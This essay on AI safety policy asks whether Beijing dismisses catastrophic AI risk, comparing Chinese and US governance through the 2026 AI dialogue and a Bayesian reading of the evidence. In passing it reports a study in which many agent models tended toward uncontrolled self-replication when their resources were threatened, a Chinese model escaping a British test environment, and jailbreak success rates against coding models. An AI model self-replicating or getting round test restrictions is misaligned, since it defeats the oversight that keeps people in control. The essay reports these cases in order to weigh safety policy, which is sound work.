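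The Association does have links to the government. When it met in Shanghai in July 2025, the head of a research centre under the state planning commission gave a speech, according to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). Members also released a new version of the Chinese companies' safety pledge there, which added a commitment to guard against risks from the most advanced AI.

The scientists and officials most worried about catastrophe still seem to have much less power than the security and industrial agencies, as Lee estimated. In November 2025 about 40 Chinese and foreign experts, led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, published a report at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. They wanted governments to be ready to suspend risky experiments and halt the release of models if a catastrophic danger appeared. But the official summaries of the conference's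 main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

The same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute, published a ranking of AI risks based on their potential harm, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated the harm from AGI escaping control as very high but gave the risk "medium-low priority", because it seemed unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. It gave higher priority to data leaks from chatbots, which are far less harmful but already happen.

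This ranking is unusually direct evidence of how an official body weighs the danger. CAICT took loss of control seriously enough to recommend long-term monitoring and preparation, but did not rank it above ordinary problems. Its method has the same weakness as wait-and-see regulation, because a danger tends to reach the top of the list only after somebody has built the technology that causes it.

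On 10 February 2026, CAICT released a second version of its AI safety benchmark, adding tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Official views on AI safety were still unsettled that spring. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the government had put AI safety on its agenda but had not "made up their mind on what they think of it". Xi's speech two months later established that loss of control was a proper subject for officials, but did not settle how much growth they should give up to prevent it.

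### What Chinese companies do

Chinese companies publish little about whether their models could cause a catastrophe. In April 2025, Alibaba described its safety work at length but did not discuss catastrophic risks. It trains models to follow safety rules, tests them with attacks before release to find weaknesses, and screens users' questions and the models' answers. Concordia AI noted that many of these methods are the same as Western ones. But Alibaba used them mostly to comply with Chinese regulations.

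Outside tests have found large gaps in the models' safeguards. In 2025 CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. These figures measure misuse by people and don't show how the models would behave if they had aims of their own.

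Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested that more directly by putting AI agents in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a threat to reduce their computing resources. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The laboratory is state-affiliated, so the study is also an example of public money going to research on catastrophic risk.

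Figures for 2026 suggest that safeguards against loss of control are not keeping up. Concordia AI runs a platform that compares leading models from several countries. The headline of its first-quarter report, as listed in the index of its *AI Safety in China*, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates". In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from changes in the tests, because Concordia AI had just introduced a new version of the platform. The same month, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a British government test environment.

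Some companies also showed signs of change that autumn. Concordia AI reported that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that Moonshot was limiting Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A staged release slows a company somewhat in a competitive market, so it is better evidence of concern than signing a pledge. But these were decisions by individual companies, and no rule required others to do the same.

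People inside the system admit that testing is weak. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) describes defences for AI as still exploratory and says evaluation is becoming harder. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC centre that helped write version 3.0, said China urgently needed regular professional testing of AI guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A regulator can't enforce a limit on dangerous abilities until it can measure them reliably. In *Science*, a group including Alibaba and DeepSeek employees urged Chinese developers to offer better evidence that their most advanced systems are safe, according to Concordia AI.

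### Which attitude fits

Beijing's record as of late 2026 is hard to reconcile with the claim that it dismisses catastrophic AI risk. The Politburo, Xi, the CAC and TC260 have all called for precautions against serious AI risks, often in material for Chinese readers, and since 2024 the language has become more specific about loss of control. Some officials may privately think the risk is exaggerated, but a leadership that dismissed it entirely would not need to keep expanding its instructions on it.

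Indifference is also a poor explanation, since Chinese officials have taken several easy precautions, including yearly guidance and state tests for deception, but none that would delay a leading Chinese model for months. This pattern best fits leaders who care about the risk but feel forced to race, although CAICT's ranking suggests that some officials feel little conflict yet because they expect the worst dangers to come later. Officials are also partly unable to do more, because regulators lack good tests and the people most worried lack power over the main ministries.

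Weak safeguards at Chinese companies are a real problem, but they don't show that China's leaders think catastrophe is impossible. A hospital deciding whether to give a Chinese AI agent access to its computers should rely on test results rather than Xi's speech. An American negotiator who wants to know whether anyone in Beijing would recognise the danger can learn more from that speech and the Politburo session than from how often Alibaba's models refuse to write attack code.

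## Does China's refusal to slow AI development show indifference to the danger?

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require deliberately slowing development. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, but the government did not officially respond. It did respond within days to a proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September.

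### From the essay to the summit

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but that America and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models.

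Amodei combined the slowdown with the chip controls because the controls would lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer pause. If American companies are six months ahead, they can pause for at most about six months before a Chinese company that keeps going catches up. But to a Chinese official, the plan means years of enforced weakness followed by negotiations in which the United States has most of the bargaining power.

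The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script" the next day. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He did not say whether AI might escape human control. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". Stan pointed out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post like White House policy. President Trump had also played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

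On 20 September Chinese and American officials discussed AI at trade talks in New York. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the discussion the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

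The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two sides had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people.

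The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?"), connected the incident channel with a near-disaster that CNN had revealed on 18 September. During the war with Iran, an American military analyst's chatbot produced a report saying that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. Neither government has linked this incident to the agreement, and AI was on the summit's expected agenda by 14 September, so CNN's story can't be the only reason for the talks. Still, even a government that thinks runaway AI is science fiction could find a channel for reporting AI failures useful in such a case.

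### What happened in November

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side had committed to slowing down.

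Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Three days earlier, Washington had again tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

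Bessent described a more specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond Xi's 2024 promise in Lima about nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports only that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control.

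It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as set for that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What Should the US-China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?"). Abiri suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The incident channel did not appear ready to use either. Two days before the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

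### What Beijing turned down

Beijing was rejecting a plan from one businessman, Amodei, and much of the plan consisted of measures to hold China back. The American president didn't support it, and Washington never asked China to slow down. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, the state newspapers Global Times and China Daily both argued that Amodei wanted to use the resulting American lead to shut China out of international rule-making.

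Anthropic had also asked for tighter chip controls before. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critical issue of the ChinAI newsletter, describes a paper Anthropic published in May, in which China either falls far behind by 2028 or stays level and brings about "authoritarian AI leadership". Chinese readers who remembered that paper could reasonably suspect that Anthropic cared more about the chips than the slowdown. That suspicion may be unfair to Amodei, but someone can hold it and still be afraid of AI.

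Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question was what cooperation on the safety of the most advanced AI would consist of if Washington wants China's help while restricting its access to the computing power needed to build such AI.

An equal proposal would have been a much better test. Suppose Washington had offered to cap the largest training runs in both countries at the same level for a year, with inspectors at both countries' biggest data centres and no new chip controls during that time. A Chinese leadership that feared AI would have had good reason to negotiate, because the cap would also stop the Americans from pulling further ahead. It might still have refused, perhaps because it expected the inspectors to spy or the cap to make America's lead permanent.

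Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dismissive leadership would have a 95 per cent chance of rejecting Amodei's plan and a worried one an 85 per cent chance. Someone who started from even odds should then raise the probability of dismissal only from 50 to about 53 per cent after the rejection. If a dismissive leadership had a 90 per cent chance of rejecting the equal proposal and a worried one a 30 per cent chance, a rejection should raise the same person's estimate from 50 to 75 per cent.

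### Scepticism more than rejection

Sheehan and Zhuang compared the official response with discussion in China's technology and business press and among people who work on AI policy. They found that the official criticism overwhelmingly addressed how Amodei and other Americans talk about China, and only touched on whether AI should develop more slowly. In their view this was predictable, because the Party will always answer an attack on itself before it considers a policy proposal.

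Much of the business and technology coverage was fairly factual. Reporters set out which American executives supported a slowdown and how the camps disagreed. Some sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Sheehan and Zhuang thought these reactions mirrored those in the United States. They also spoke to influential people in Chinese AI policy, some of whom were increasingly worried about the most advanced systems and interested in slowing development as one possible response.

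These conversations are Sheehan and Zhuang's most direct evidence of concern and the hardest to check, because the pair did not name the people they spoke to or say how many there were. Chinese experts who talk to researchers from a Washington think tank may well be more open to a slowdown than their colleagues. Sheehan and Zhuang did not exaggerate their findings, and wrote that the wider community was "in no way embracing pacing".

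Both kinds of scepticism appear in Chinese state media. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that "No company will actually slow down", because each wants its rivals to stop while it continues (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Li Yong, a trade researcher, came closest to dismissing the danger itself. He called the talk of runaway AI a story that companies tell to protect their interests, and a face-saving excuse for huge investments that have not given them an overwhelming lead. The newspaper chose which experts to quote, so their agreement shows little about Chinese opinion in general.

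Some Chinese scientists may also find Amodei's timetable implausible. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, found that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Someone who expects gradual progress could take loss of control seriously and still see no need to stop within a year. This view may be becoming less common, since Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement.

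### Reasons to read the refusal as indifference

If Beijing objected only to the unfairness of Amodei's plan, it could have published a fair one. Xi had called in July for measures to prevent loss of control, and he could have suggested some during a state visit in September. He proposed no limit on how capable models may become or how fast companies may build them. A country that is behind has less reason to propose a limit first, because it may preserve its rival's lead. But leaders who thought the danger was both great and near would probably have tried something.

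The dialogue is also weak evidence of concern. It began in trade talks and requires nothing of either country. Xi gives up little by talking about human control, because the Party wants to control everything anyway. According to Wang Zhiyuan, Chinese officials had not clearly accepted responsibility for the incident channel by late September, and the two sides still disagreed about who would decide what counted as a serious threat. Guo welcomed further talks with Washington on 28 September but said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for AI governance, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China has more allies at the UN, but negotiations among nearly 200 countries are also a good way to delay a decision.

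Gao Wen's comments in Hong Kong on 2 December fit poorly with the idea that Chinese experts object only to Amodei's terms. "Development is paramount," he said, and China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another", according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI and co-wrote the 2021 paper that called catastrophe the default result of runaway AI. He knows the argument, so he must either think the danger is far off or give it less weight than growth. He did want regulation to make AI trustworthy, which isn't indifference.

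Other people close to the government want the talks to produce firm commitments. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed people involved in the negotiations for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?"). The article called for the two countries to define which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. It said verbal promises would not be enough, and called for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens if a country fails to report. It was written in Chinese for domestic readers, so it was not simply a show for foreigners. But neither government announced any such rules after the Shenzhen summit.

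The refusal itself is therefore very weak evidence of whether Beijing is indifferent. The lack of a Chinese counter-proposal is somewhat stronger evidence, but it fits both a leadership that gives catastrophe little weight and one that worries about it but expects Washington to reject or cheat on any limit.

### What would separate the two readings

A Chinese proposal would be good evidence of concern if it set a definite limit, included a way to check compliance and required real sacrifices from Chinese companies. A limit set just above the best Chinese models would restrain only American companies, which would be Amodei's plan in reverse. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If Trump offered equal limits there and Xi refused without suggesting changes, the case that China is indifferent to the danger would become much stronger.

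The incident channel could provide evidence too. If Beijing told Washington that a Chinese model had escaped from a test, it would admit an embarrassing failure and reveal something about the model's abilities. A warning about an American model would require neither. Silence would be hard to interpret, because there might have been no incident, or a company or local official might have hidden one from Beijing.

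A delay to a leading Chinese model would show concern about the danger only if safety was the reason. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tencent said in November its next model would be late, and that an analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed American chip controls for delays at Chinese companies. Much stronger evidence would be a regulator holding back a finished model for several months because it had failed a test for deception or escape, even though the company had enough chips to run it and American rivals were releasing theirs.

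## Would the same evidence show that the United States is indifferent?

American officials have also said that winning comes first, bought commercial AI for the armed forces, encouraged enormous investment and used computers to watch people. If such evidence shows that a government dismisses catastrophic AI risk, it should show the same about the US government.

### Winning first

At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He also said that when a dominant company requests safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would help the public or the company.

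Near the end, Vance added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Quoting the hand-wringing line without this caveat would be as unfair as quoting China's slogan about development without the sentence on security that follows it. But the caveat was thin, because he proposed no precautions against accidents or a loss of control. He promised only to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to keep adversaries from acquiring threatening AI. The dangers he described came from people, such as authoritarian governments that use AI for spying and propaganda. He compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which could serve liberty but was dangerous in the wrong hands.

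The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which China signed. The declaration was not binding, so it would be hasty to conclude from that week alone that Beijing was the more careful government.

Five months later, the administration set out the same priorities in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, three senior officials wrote that the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. They praised President Trump for cancelling President Biden's AI order, and summed up their policy on data centres and energy as "Build, Baby, Build!" They wanted American industry to adopt a "try-first" culture, and agencies to limit AI funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. In the press release *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Secretary of State Marco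 Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable".

As in China's 2017 plan, the ambitions come with safety measures. The White House admitted that experts poorly understand how the most advanced AI works, and it proposed a military research programme on interpreting and controlling such systems. It wanted government scientists to test whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also recommended that any institution receiving federal research money be required to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The government would enforce this rule rather than rely on promises, which would help guard against an engineered pandemic.

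The White House wanted to understand AI better partly so that the armed forces could use it where lives are at stake. The PLA likely has the same reason to pay for tests of its own systems. The White House's safety proposals mostly concern misuse, foreign attacks and unpredictable behaviour. China's standards body TC260 has written in much more detail about AI that resists human control.

### Money, the military and surveillance

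Judged by spending, the United States looks more like a country in a headlong race than China does. Vance told the Paris audience that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in America. Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate in January 2025, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years.

Most of this money comes from private investors, who hope to profit whatever the president thinks about catastrophe. The same is true of private investors in China. Large investments show that many people expect AI to be valuable, and they would expect that whether or not they thought it dangerous.

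The White House wrote that the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces". It told the Pentagon to list the tasks it most wanted to automate and to hand each one over to AI permanently, as soon as practicable after AI could do it. It also wanted agreements that would give the military priority access to private companies' computers in a national emergency. An American official who read that last proposal in a Chinese document would probably call it military-civil fusion. Chinese specialists regard the United States as the best at fusion.

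A chatbot report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship. Western critics expect this sort of incident from a reckless China. But it could equally show that the safeguards worked, because a senior analyst caught the mistake.

Surveillance is the weakest parallel. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. American police have since bought facial recognition from private companies, and intelligence agencies buy commercial data about citizens. When the White House released its plan, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that the country must avoid "Orwellian uses of AI". But none of these American practices resembles the police platform in Xinjiang that helped send thousands of people to camps in a single week.

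### A company that said no

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows the clearest difference between the two countries. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

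Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later his staff ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

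Officials may object on principle when a supplier limits what the military can lawfully do, so Hegseth's demand doesn't prove that he planned to use AI for mass surveillance or to let machines kill on their own. But if a Chinese minister had blacklisted DeepSeek for refusing to drop a ban on autonomous weapons, American commentators would very likely have treated that as proof that Beijing did not care about the danger.

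Anthropic could respond in ways that a Chinese company could not. It sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that one of the designations was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after labelling it a risk, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

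The courts gave Anthropic only limited protection. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). So an American company can refuse the military and stay in business, but it may lose the military as a customer.

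Journalists and courts have also exposed American surveillance and sometimes stopped it. Newspapers published Snowden's documents, an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the bulk collection of phone records was illegal, and Congress ended it the same year. States can also act when the federal government won't. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control.

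### Heuer's method

Intelligence analysts often have to judge what a foreign leadership thinks from evidence that fits several answers. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA veteran Richards Heuer offered them a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses.

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer wrote that analysts usually choose the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does. This goes wrong because most of the evidence may fit other answers just as well. He told analysts to draw a table with every reasonable hypothesis across the top and the evidence down the side, then take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how probable it would be under each hypothesis.

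A fact that is equally likely under every explanation supports none of them. Heuer compared this kind of weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

His main example was whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. In his made-up table, Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate had no value as evidence, since he might have said it whether or not he planned to. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents were much stronger evidence, because they were more likely if an attack was coming. Vance's speech and the Chinese slogan are both closer to Saddam's statement than to the broadcasts.

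Heuer also wanted analysts to try to disprove hypotheses, notice what was missing, and mark evidence that somebody could easily fake. He warned them not to rule out deception just because they had seen no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. Analysts who follow that advice should remain open to the possibility that Beijing publishes warnings about AI to reassure its rivals.

In one test, analysts trained in the method did little better than untrained ones. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, asked 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts had 12 clues, and knew how common each clue was in each tribe and how large the tribes were. Half had received half a day's training in Heuer's method. Nine of the 25 trained analysts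 chose the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose answers could be scored.

The training did make analysts more likely to consider how well each clue distinguished between the tribes, which 20 trained analysts did, compared with eight untrained ones. But only three trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 untrained ones. Heuer's method mostly counts the evidence against each hypothesis, and Dhami and colleagues pointed out that it gives no guidance on how to revise beliefs in light of new evidence. His question about each piece of evidence is still a good one, but probability theory provides a better way to combine the answers.

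### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government either dismisses catastrophic AI risk, and so is indifferent, or worries about it but feels forced to race. Someone who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1.

If, as before, an indifferent government has a 90 per cent chance of using growth-first slogans and a worried one has an 80 per cent chance, the indifferent government is 1.125 times as likely to use them. Seeing the slogans therefore moves the odds of indifference from even to 1.125 to 1, a probability of about 53 per cent (1.125 divided by 2.125). Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again.

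| Evidence | How many times as likely if the government is indifferent | Probability of indifference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 50% |
| Growth-first slogans | 1.125 | 53% |
| Military-civil fusion | 1.2 | 57% |
| State targets | 1.1 | 60% |
| Mass surveillance | 1.5 | 69% |

Four weak pieces of evidence can therefore add up to a fairly strong case, and people who cite all four are right that we should also judge the pieces together. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces are independent. This means that once we know whether a government is indifferent or worried, learning that it has growth-first slogans doesn't change how likely it is to have military-civil fusion.

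That is very unlikely here, because a single desire for national power could produce all four. A government that wants to be strong will praise growth, use civilian technology in its army, set targets for important industries and closely watch possible opponents at home.

In the extreme case, suppose that every power-seeking government does all four things and no other government does any of them, and that 90 per cent of indifferent governments and 80 per cent of worried ones seek power. We would then learn from the first piece of evidence that the government seeks power, and the other three would add nothing. The probability of indifference would be 53 per cent after the first piece and would stay there after all four. The real situation is probably between the extremes, so with these ratios the probability would lie between 53 and 69 per cent.

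An official document that describes AI escaping human control, like TC260's framework, lowers the probability of indifference. If an indifferent government has a 30 per cent chance of publishing one and a worried government has a 70 per cent chance, the probability falls from 69 per cent to 49 per cent, slightly below its original value, or from 53 per cent to 33 per cent.

This one document slightly more than cancels the other four pieces of evidence, even if they are independent, so the result depends heavily on how much weight it should get. Heuer would ask how easily somebody could fake it, and a standards body can copy a scenario from Western writers with almost no effort. If an indifferent government had a 60 per cent chance of publishing the document, the probability of indifference would fall only from 69 to 66 per cent.

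Starting opinions matter too. Someone who began 80 per cent sure that Beijing was indifferent would still be 79 per cent sure after all five pieces of evidence in the original example. Two people who strongly disagreed at the start would still disagree, and each could honestly say that the evidence gave them no reason to change their mind.

Suppose we repeat the calculation for the United States, using American speeches, military contracts and investment. If the first three ratios stay the same and the ratio for surveillance drops to 1.1, because American surveillance is much milder, the probability that the American government is indifferent would be 62 per cent. Anyone who thinks this is far too high probably has other evidence in mind, such as the government's tests of leading models or its proposal on synthetic DNA. That evidence is a good reason to lower the figure, but then Chinese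 safety guidance and tests should lower China's figure as well.

### Two objections

The comparison may show only that both governments are indifferent. We don't know for certain what American leaders believe either, so we can't test the evidence by treating the United States as a government that takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. Vance mentioned AI safety in order to set it aside, and Trump has rejected a slowdown, while the Chinese slogan isn't about AI at all. Someone worried about catastrophe could reasonably conclude that neither government takes it seriously enough.

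This objection is sound, but it doesn't support the claim that the United States would be careful if China were. If both governments are indifferent, Washington's attitude is as much of an obstacle to a slowdown as Beijing's. If the American government is worried, then worried governments also produce this kind of evidence, so it is a poor way to identify an indifferent one.

The other objection is that the same words can be more worrying in a country with few independent checks. Vance didn't order any American company to stop testing its models in his speech, and Anthropic refused a direct demand from the Pentagon. In China, officials throughout the country learn from the leadership's slogans what their superiors want, and companies can rarely disagree in public, so fewer people can compensate if the leadership is careless.

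That is mainly a reason to worry more about the consequences of indifference in China. It doesn't make indifference more likely, and it can also make a dangerous model easier to stop. If Xi decided that a model was too dangerous, he could probably block its release within a day, whereas an American president who tried might spend months in court.

But the lack of checks does make ignored warnings harder to discover. If the Pentagon ignored a warning that one of its AI systems was unsafe, a reporter, a lawsuit or a congressional committee would have a fair chance of eventually revealing it, whereas outsiders would probably never hear of it if the PLA did the same. The absence of known Chinese cases is therefore much less reassuring than the absence of American ones would be, and people who judge Beijing have to rely more on its public statements, the evidence Heuer trusted least.
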